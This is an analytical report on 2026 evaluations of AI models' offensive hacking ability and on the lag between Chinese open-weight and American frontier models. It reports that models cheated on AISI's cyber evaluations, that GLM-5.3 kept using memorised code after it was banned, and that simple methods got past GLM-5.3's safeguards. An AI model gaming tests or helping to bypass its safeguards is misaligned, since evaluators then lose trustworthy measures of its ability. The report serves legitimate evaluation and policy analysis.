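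A three-month doubling time would mean growth of about 17 times a year, but it rests on few long tasks. In May AISI's longest task took a human 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. Other groups' estimates are closer to the February figure. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software work. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus found 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024 and said it was probably underestimating progress because its token budget was small too. It is well established that the models are improving, but the measured speed depends on how much computing the testers allow.

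### What carries over to a government network

The largest bias concerns detection, and it makes the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-monitored network. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responds to an attack. A model could complete either range with activity conspicuous enough to get a real intruder caught within minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. This bias matters more for a federal agency than for a small water district, which may have nobody monitoring its network at night.

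Planting an attack path also makes the models look more capable, because it guarantees that a way through exists. AISI has some evidence on how models perform without a planted path, from Zero Energy and from an exercise on its own research platform. In that exercise, AISI reports, a frontier model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data, for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Like the companies in Project Glasswing, though, AISI was searching its own system.

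All of these ranges start the model inside the network. That overstates what it could do against an agency it has not yet entered, but it is a fair test for a state that already has a stolen password or an infected machine. Two other conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack. It lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it didn't work in the simulation.

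Zero Energy differs from a government network in ways that could bias the result in either direction. It is small and tidy, with no real users, cloud services or forgotten old machines. An intruder could get lost more easily in a government network, but would also find more neglected systems to exploit. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own.

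Cheating is a less obvious problem. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer through a fault in the test, its score overstates its skill unless the testers notice. ExploitBench's automatic marking makes cheating harder, but a simulated network gives models more ways to cheat.

Testing with the safeguards switched off gives scores that are too high for an attacker using the public version of an American model. The test conditions are about right for a state that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, though the Chinese open-weight models tested so far score lower than the American ones.

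Other biases make the models look weaker than they would be in a state's hands. AISI runs them with fairly simple software, limits their budgets and, in Zero Energy, kept the internet off. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. A state could easily spend far more than $85 on an important target, and it could try repeatedly. If a model completes an attack three times in ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. In a real network, however, each failure might alert the defender, so repetition works better across many weakly watched targets than against one well-guarded agency. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is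 a fair description of the models' technical skill, but it does not cover stealth.

The models also worked alone. A state would pair them with experienced hackers, who could choose the target, fix a run that got stuck and tell the model when to avoid actions that might be detected. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

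## How many months separate Chinese models from American ones

Chinese open-weight models score lower than American frontier models on tests of hacking skill, but defenders also need to know how long the American lead lasts. Testers measure this as a lag, the time one model takes to match a level of ability another has reached. Most estimates for 2026 put the lag in hacking ability at four to eight months. These estimates cover open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely, and the strongest of those come from Chinese companies.

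### How testers turn scores into months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the earlier American model that got the same test score as a Chinese model and count the months between their releases. AISI did this in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) had released on 16 June. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of four months. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

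AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few simulated networks and many narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a step or because it can't keep a long job going. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then got stuck.

CAISI uses a statistical method from exam marking, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task at the same time. On the scale of points that CAISI reports, the chance that a model solves a task is

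p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

so 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI then plots the abilities against release dates and reads off how long ago American models were at the Chinese model's level. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

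This method can combine tests of very different difficulty, and it doesn't need an American model with exactly the same score. But it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability.

### Why the answer depends on the test

There are at least four different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lagged American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models that were about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On AISI's narrow tasks, it was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months old. In The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability, so the lag there was more than seven months.

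Neither the two-month nor the eight-month figure measures hacking specifically. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks behind the two-month figure, which may have biased it. For the eight-month figure, CAISI avoided that bias by committing to its tests before it saw any results, and it included two non-public tests that a developer could not easily have trained on. But CAISI's estimate gives equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics and natural science, so hacking made up only a fifth of it. The only hacking benchmark was a set of 285 puzzle-like challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and Opus 4.6 solved 46 per cent. CAISI ran the DeepSeek model on only some of the challenges and estimated that it would solve 32 per cent.

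CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. This put it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. AISI had also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using its own private tasks. The two results together are better evidence than either alone because two governments' testers reached the same match with different tests.

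Price also affects how much a lag matters. AISI estimated that a full-length run in The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about seventy times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

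Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the newest American models. In the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It did not gain full control on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading American models did so on an average of 20. In The Last Ones it averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

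The two agencies did not convert those results into months, but the cyber range scores allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February and AISI recorded 22 for Mythos Preview in April, so American models passed Kimi K3's level between those dates, which puts the lag at three to five months on this test. Kimi K3 had not yet reached the level American models had reached in April on full control in ExploitBench.

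### Three estimates for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to further training. A Chinese developer could therefore greatly improve a model's hacking ability in two months without paying to train a new base model.

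CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that CAISI used four benchmarks and put the lag at about four months. The scores included 40.4 per cent on SEC-Bench Pro and 7.7 per cent on OSS-Fuzz. Because scores differ this much between benchmarks, a raw score means little without another model's score on the same test.

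The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag with its own index, which also combines several hacking benchmarks. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The four-month and six-to-seven-month estimates disagree about whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before was January or February, when no announced model came close to that skill. Both estimates could be reasonable if GLM-5.3 is better than the best American model of February but worse than the best of April, since the lag would then depend on which of the two a tester chose as the match.

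The security company Irregular, which had also assessed GPT-6 Astra, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry an attack through many dependent stages. In 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents, the model had to choose a route, coordinate the steps and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on this kind of work.

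American models were much further along by then. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports a second result of 12 out of 12 for leading closed models. Irregular used different scenarios in each assessment, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

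These are the main estimates side by side. The last one is a rough inference from Irregular's account.

| Tester and date | Chinese model | Test | American model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
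| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Four hacking benchmarks | Not stated | About 4 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | Not stated | 6 to 7 |
| Irregular, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage attack scenarios | GPT-5.2 | About 8 |

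Chinese models are closest to American ones on short, self-contained problems and furthest behind on long operations. An earlier study by the research firm Lyptus compared the length of task that models could complete and found a lag between those two extremes. According to The Decoder, the study put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. As of early December 2026, no tester appears to have published a newer estimate of the hacking lag.

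### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) assessed GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, an American competitor of the model's developer. They tested the model in isolated environments, with benchmarks and alongside human researchers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, dated 29 September, they wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived" outside Anthropic's control.

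On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Each rate is uncertain by about plus or minus three percentage points, so the test does not show which model is better. Mythos Preview's rate looks low beside its result when the benchmark's designers ran it. The Decoder reports that it then gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws, with occasional human hints. But the designers counted flaws and Anthropic counted attempts, so a flaw that a model can exploit only occasionally would raise the designers' figure much more than Anthropic's.

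The second benchmark, Anthropic's own, measured how often a model could take over a program's control flow, so that the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next. GLM-5.3 did this in 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A difference of about two tasks is too small to rank the models. The contrast with older and rival models is more informative, because GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero. So there is evidence that one Chinese company's model had caught up with Mythos Preview, but Chinese models in general had not.

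Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. In a separate test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. Skilled people were involved in these demonstrations, and Kumari describes no comparable session with Mythos Preview.

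The models differed most in their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. When asked directly for harmful help, GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware. But anyone who has the weights can alter them, and a copy altered by Anthropic refused only a small share of harmful requests while keeping most of its ability. IlSoftware.it notes that the researchers did not run the code the model wrote in the safeguard tests, so these percentages measure how often the model complied, not how often an attack would have succeeded.

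CAISI had found something similar in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. This matters less for states than for criminals, since a government with its own copy and engineers would not have relied on the developer's permission anyway. Tom's Hardware points out that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That would stop many criminals, but not a large intelligence service.

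Anthropic had reasons to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous. It sells models that compete with Z.ai's, it was campaigning for regulation, and it was considering a stock market listing. But announcing that a free model matches its own restricted model on a leading test hardly helps its sales. CAISI has no product to sell, and its estimate of a four-month lag points to the same period, mid-April. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, 54.4 per cent, is also close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. So three parties with different interests agree about exploit writing. The longer lags in Epoch AI's index and Irregular's scenarios, which also cover other skills, are a reason not to extend Anthropic's comparison to everything a hacker does.

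### Why Chinese models lead at finding flaws and trail at exploiting them

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 four months after Mythos Preview came out. By then Anthropic had a better model, Mythos 5, and Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with that one. According to figures Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 led by 78.0 per cent to 54.4 per cent.

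Part of the explanation is what CyberGym measures. The model has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, which is some way from discovering an unknown and useful one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed zero-days after human checking. The two leading scores are also close together and fairly near the maximum, which makes it hard to see a difference. According to Epoch AI, this was partly why the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was hard to see in April.

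Exploiting a flaw takes several steps, and a failure at any of them ends the attempt, so small differences in reliability compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model succeeds at each of five steps 90 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. The first would complete all five steps 59 per cent of the time and the second 77 per cent, although the two would look almost equal on a one-step test.

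Training may widen the gap further. Crashes happen often and give a developer a clear, automatic signal to train on. Complete exploits are rare, so a model gets much less practice at producing them. This may explain why GLM-5.3 improved unevenly, but Z.ai has not published enough about its training to confirm it.

Memorised code can also inflate scores for finding flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security. When Irregular banned the use of memorised code in other tests, GLM-5.3 still used it repeatedly. Such scores are therefore weaker evidence of skill on unfamiliar government software, but memorisation doesn't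 explain why GLM-5.3 would beat Mythos 5, because closed models also draw on memorised code.

A model that trails at exploitation can still be dangerous. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI report that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. A model that found promising flaws would also give freelance hackers like those QTFY traded with more to work on, even if it couldn't write the final exploit.

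### Objections to the estimates

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure models from different periods with one set of benchmarks, because an old test becomes too easy to separate the leaders and a new one may be so hard that all the older models fail it. The criticism was not aimed at CAISI, but it applies to CAISI's method. CAISI partly addresses the problem by linking old and new benchmarks through the models that took both. These links are weak when data are scarce, and for Kimi K3 CAISI had only ExploitBench, a limitation it acknowledged by giving that model a wider margin of error.

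A deeper problem is that the lag estimate treats hacking as a single ability. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzle-like challenges (70.5 per cent to 65.6) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7 to 57.2). No single number can represent both results, so the estimated lag depends on how many tests of each kind CAISI includes.

The testers may also underrate Chinese models by running them with plain, standard software. AISI said that its set-up probably underrated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models built through unauthorised distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) only appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks". Noah Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this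 was no longer consistently true, citing the security skills of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

CAISI's choice to test American models with their system-level safeguards off matters more for policy, because a foreign hacker without special access gets only the filtered public versions. For that hacker, the usable gap is smaller than CAISI measured, and the Chinese model may be the better tool for some tasks.

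It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimates of the gap shrank between 2025 and July 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October is no shorter than the lower end of AISI's range for 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The groups use different tests, so these figures can't establish a trend.

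### The date, worked from public releases

An ability to write exploits that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations became available for anyone to download in under five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months and one week later, and released its weights about two weeks after that. The gap was shorter for attacking weak networks. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which could also complete The Last Ones, though less often, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced.

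By the end of August 2026 at the latest, therefore, any foreign state could have had a model that roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The earliest date is harder to establish because a state might have obtained such a model before the public did, either from a domestic developer or by theft.

A model that matched Mythos Preview was still behind the frontier once GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, came out on 4 September, about a week after GLM-5.3's weights. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that American models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as Chinese models can. If it doubles every three months, American models can handle tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long.

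If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model at GPT-6 Astra's level, able to solve AISI's Zero Energy range, would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI cautioned that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and Chinese developers may limit the hacking ability of the models they release.

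## Ways a foreign state could have had the capability earlier

By the end of August 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. A foreign state could have had that ability sooner by using American models through false accounts, copying them by distillation, stealing their weights, or getting a Chinese model before its release. It could also have made up for a weaker model with skilled hackers. There is good evidence that Chinese companies and hackers did some of these things, but none that a state had a model equal to Mythos Preview before the end of August.

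### American models through false accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but a large grey market does. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises Zilan Qian's profile of this market. Suppliers register accounts in bulk, take payment through Chinese systems, and use forged documents or recruited stand-ins where a company checks identity. Relay services known as "transfer stations" pass on customers' requests and hide where they came from. Customers pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because some sellers charge for a frontier model and secretly supply a cheaper one.

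An intelligence service can buy access to American models through relay services as easily as a student can. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a suspected Chinese group used Claude this way during an intrusion. A foreign state could therefore have used any public American model from about the day of its release.

The state would have got the public version, though, with the safeguards on. Those safeguards may partly explain why the public GPT-5.5 did so much worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in April. Anthropic's researchers found that simple methods never got past Claude's safeguards, but a state has more sophisticated ones.

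Ordinary customers could not buy Mythos Preview, so a state would have had to take over the account of an organisation in Project Glasswing or recruit somebody who worked there. No state is publicly known to have done this.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of prompts and trains a weaker model on the answers. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work, write out its reasoning step by step, or invent tasks for the weaker model to practise on. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

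Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, which a hacking agent also needs. Anthropic said it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

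Uren reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In its letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic argued that such campaigns would bring China "Mythos Preview-level" hacking ability sooner.

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in an advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies traced the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and accused Moonshot of drawing on 18 American models, including Fable 5. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The advisory repeats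 details from Anthropic's account, such as MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so it is only partly independent of that account.

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence of this. They also did not allege that the government directed the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

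It is less clear that distillation passes on hacking skill. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so the answers a rival collects contain little of that skill. The Decoder suggests that this is why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits. Alibaba also could not have copied Mythos Preview directly, because ordinary accounts had no access to it. But GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai, another of the accused companies, writes exploits well. Reasoning copied from American models may have made Z.ai's own training of models to find flaws more productive, although nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

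An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Even if that is right, distilling American models does not by itself imply that a state had the capability earlier, because a Chinese model's release date already reflects any time its developer saved. A state would have gained time only by using the distilled model before its public release.

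### Theft of model weights

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. The standard way to judge how well a company guards against this comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024), which identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed. For example, an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states might have a more than 80 per cent chance. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger category of attacker than the level below.

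On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below Level 3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* says Level 3 may stop criminals but is probably too weak against a state such as China. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report.

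Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, and that the company discloses little about its security so as not to help attackers, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. RAND may therefore have missed protections that Anthropic keeps secret, which is a reason to doubt the exact rating. There is little reason to doubt the conclusion, because Anthropic had already conceded it. In an August risk report, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against state hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

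Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These steps would slow their research, which Anthropic has started to accept. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports.

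Weak security shows that a theft was possible, but ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that one happened. There is some evidence of attempts. Google's researchers reported in September 2026 that Chinese hackers were targeting proprietary AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone had heard of one attack on an American company's AI data centre in which the attacker stole intellectual property. It did not name the attacker, and the stolen material may not have been model weights.

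The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that Chinese companies did not have Claude's weights in the spring of 2026. Alibaba would have had little reason to run 28.8 million exchanges through false accounts if it already had the weights. But an intelligence service that stole them might not have shared them with Alibaba or anyone else.

Such a service could have afforded to run the model. In the week that Anthropic announced Mythos, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* included a guess that a model of that size would need about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day. That is less than $4 million a year for one running copy, which might be slow. The article stressed that these figures were rough and that a model also depends on the tools around it, which a thief would have to steal or rebuild.

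Theft could have given a state this capability earlier than any other route could. Anthropic must have finished training Mythos Preview some time before it announced the model on 7 April, and a state that stole it could have had it before the companies in Project Glasswing began fixing their software.

### Models that a laboratory or a state keeps to itself

Z.ai must have had GLM-5.3 in-house before it announced the model in mid-August. If the weaker GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's best model when it came out in mid-June, Z.ai reached Mythos Preview's level at writing exploits between those dates. In that case, the Chinese government could have had GLM-5.3 up to about two months before the public.

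Z.ai's co-founder, Jie Tang, predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. This suggests that Z.ai did not yet have such a model, though he might have made the prediction to hide one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Reuters reported in June that the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology claimed to have built an equivalent of Mythos. The company had a commercial reason to make the claim, and no independent tester appears to have checked it.

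A state could also build a model and keep it secret. In July, four ChinaTalk writers debated this possibility for the Chinese equivalent of Mythos that they expected soon. They considered an open release, a staged release that began with ministries and trusted companies, and a model that the state kept for itself. Three of them gave the secret model a 10 to 20 per cent chance. The fourth, Irene Zhang, gave it 45 per cent and thought it the most likely outcome.

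Zhang argues that a model is easier to hide than a factory. China has run secret strategic projects before, including its nuclear weapons programme. Nobody outside the country has a confident estimate of how much computing power it has, because satellite images of a data centre do not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. The main obstacle to secrecy is that China has few leading AI researchers. They know one another and many have worked abroad, so their colleagues would notice if a group of them disappeared into a state project. Another writer doubted that the state could match the pace of private laboratories if it took them over.

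The release of GLM-5.3's weights is some evidence against a secret state model. Beijing evidently had no firm rule in August against publishing models like GLM-5.3, although Reuters had reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access. A separate state model could still exist, but no one has published evidence of one. The percentages are forecasts of what Beijing would do.

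### Weaker models directed by skilled staff

A state with good hackers may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 got part of the way through some ExploitBench exploits but completed none, and an expert might be able to finish some of them by hand. The model also did not refuse such work in CAISI's tests.

Some Chinese hackers already work this way. In May 2026 Google described how they gave models specialised datasets on past vulnerabilities, which helped the models notice logic flaws in programs that they would otherwise have missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Tom Kellerman of the security company TrendAI told the magazine that China's advantage lies less in the AI than in how its hacking groups pool tools, intelligence and access to victims.

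Nobody appears to have measured how an expert with a weaker model compares with Mythos Preview working alone. Expert help also makes the strongest models more effective, so it doesn't necessarily close the gap between a state and its rival. But an expert with a weaker model may still be enough against a particular target.

This route has no clear starting date. In September 2024, QTFY, the Chinese contractor, was already breaking into federal networks with zero-days. It took up AI around that time, when models were far weaker. If "the capability" means getting into American agencies through unknown flaws, China had it by then. AI models have since made it possible to find and exploit such flaws faster and with fewer experts.

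### How old the flaw is, and how old the tool is

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A foreign state would have had to find the flaw before it could attack OpenBSD through it, and for almost all of those 27 years that would have required a person to look at the right piece of code and see the mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people searching OpenBSD had, between them, a 1 per cent chance each year of finding the flaw. The chance that somebody found it within 27 years would be 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24 per cent. A tool that searched a hundred times as fast would do the same amount of searching in just over three months, so a rival that had it for one summer would be about as likely to have found the flaw as all the human searchers over those 27 years.

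The flaw survived until 2026, so nobody who would have reported it had found it, but spies could have found it and kept quiet. Defenders should therefore assume that a rival might have used an old flaw at any time since it appeared. The risk that a rival has found many such flaws rose sharply only when rivals could get tools like Mythos Preview, in August 2026 or somewhat earlier according to the evidence above.

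### The cryptographic weaknesses

The same distinction applies to encryption. Much of it depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is quick, for example, but ordinary computers would take an impractically long time to work out which two primes produced the result. A mathematical shortcut for the reverse calculation would let an eavesdropper read messages protected this way.

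On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It called them a "significant threat" and urged operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with other US officials, it added that the threat was not immediate and widespread.

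In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", and they do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

Neither statement names the affected systems. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that AI companies had briefed him and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common methods, was affected. Gongora quotes Prince in *Digital security* but notes that no breakthrough against existing encryption has been confirmed. Some newspapers reported that the companies had built software that could break encryption standards, which is more than the companies said.

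The weaknesses have existed as long as the systems that contain them, so a government's mathematicians could have found them at any time and kept them secret. The tools used to find them are months old, but less powerful ones were already making progress in the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a new signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

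Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third with an equally good model could do so too. The laboratories have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, which makes this inference weaker.

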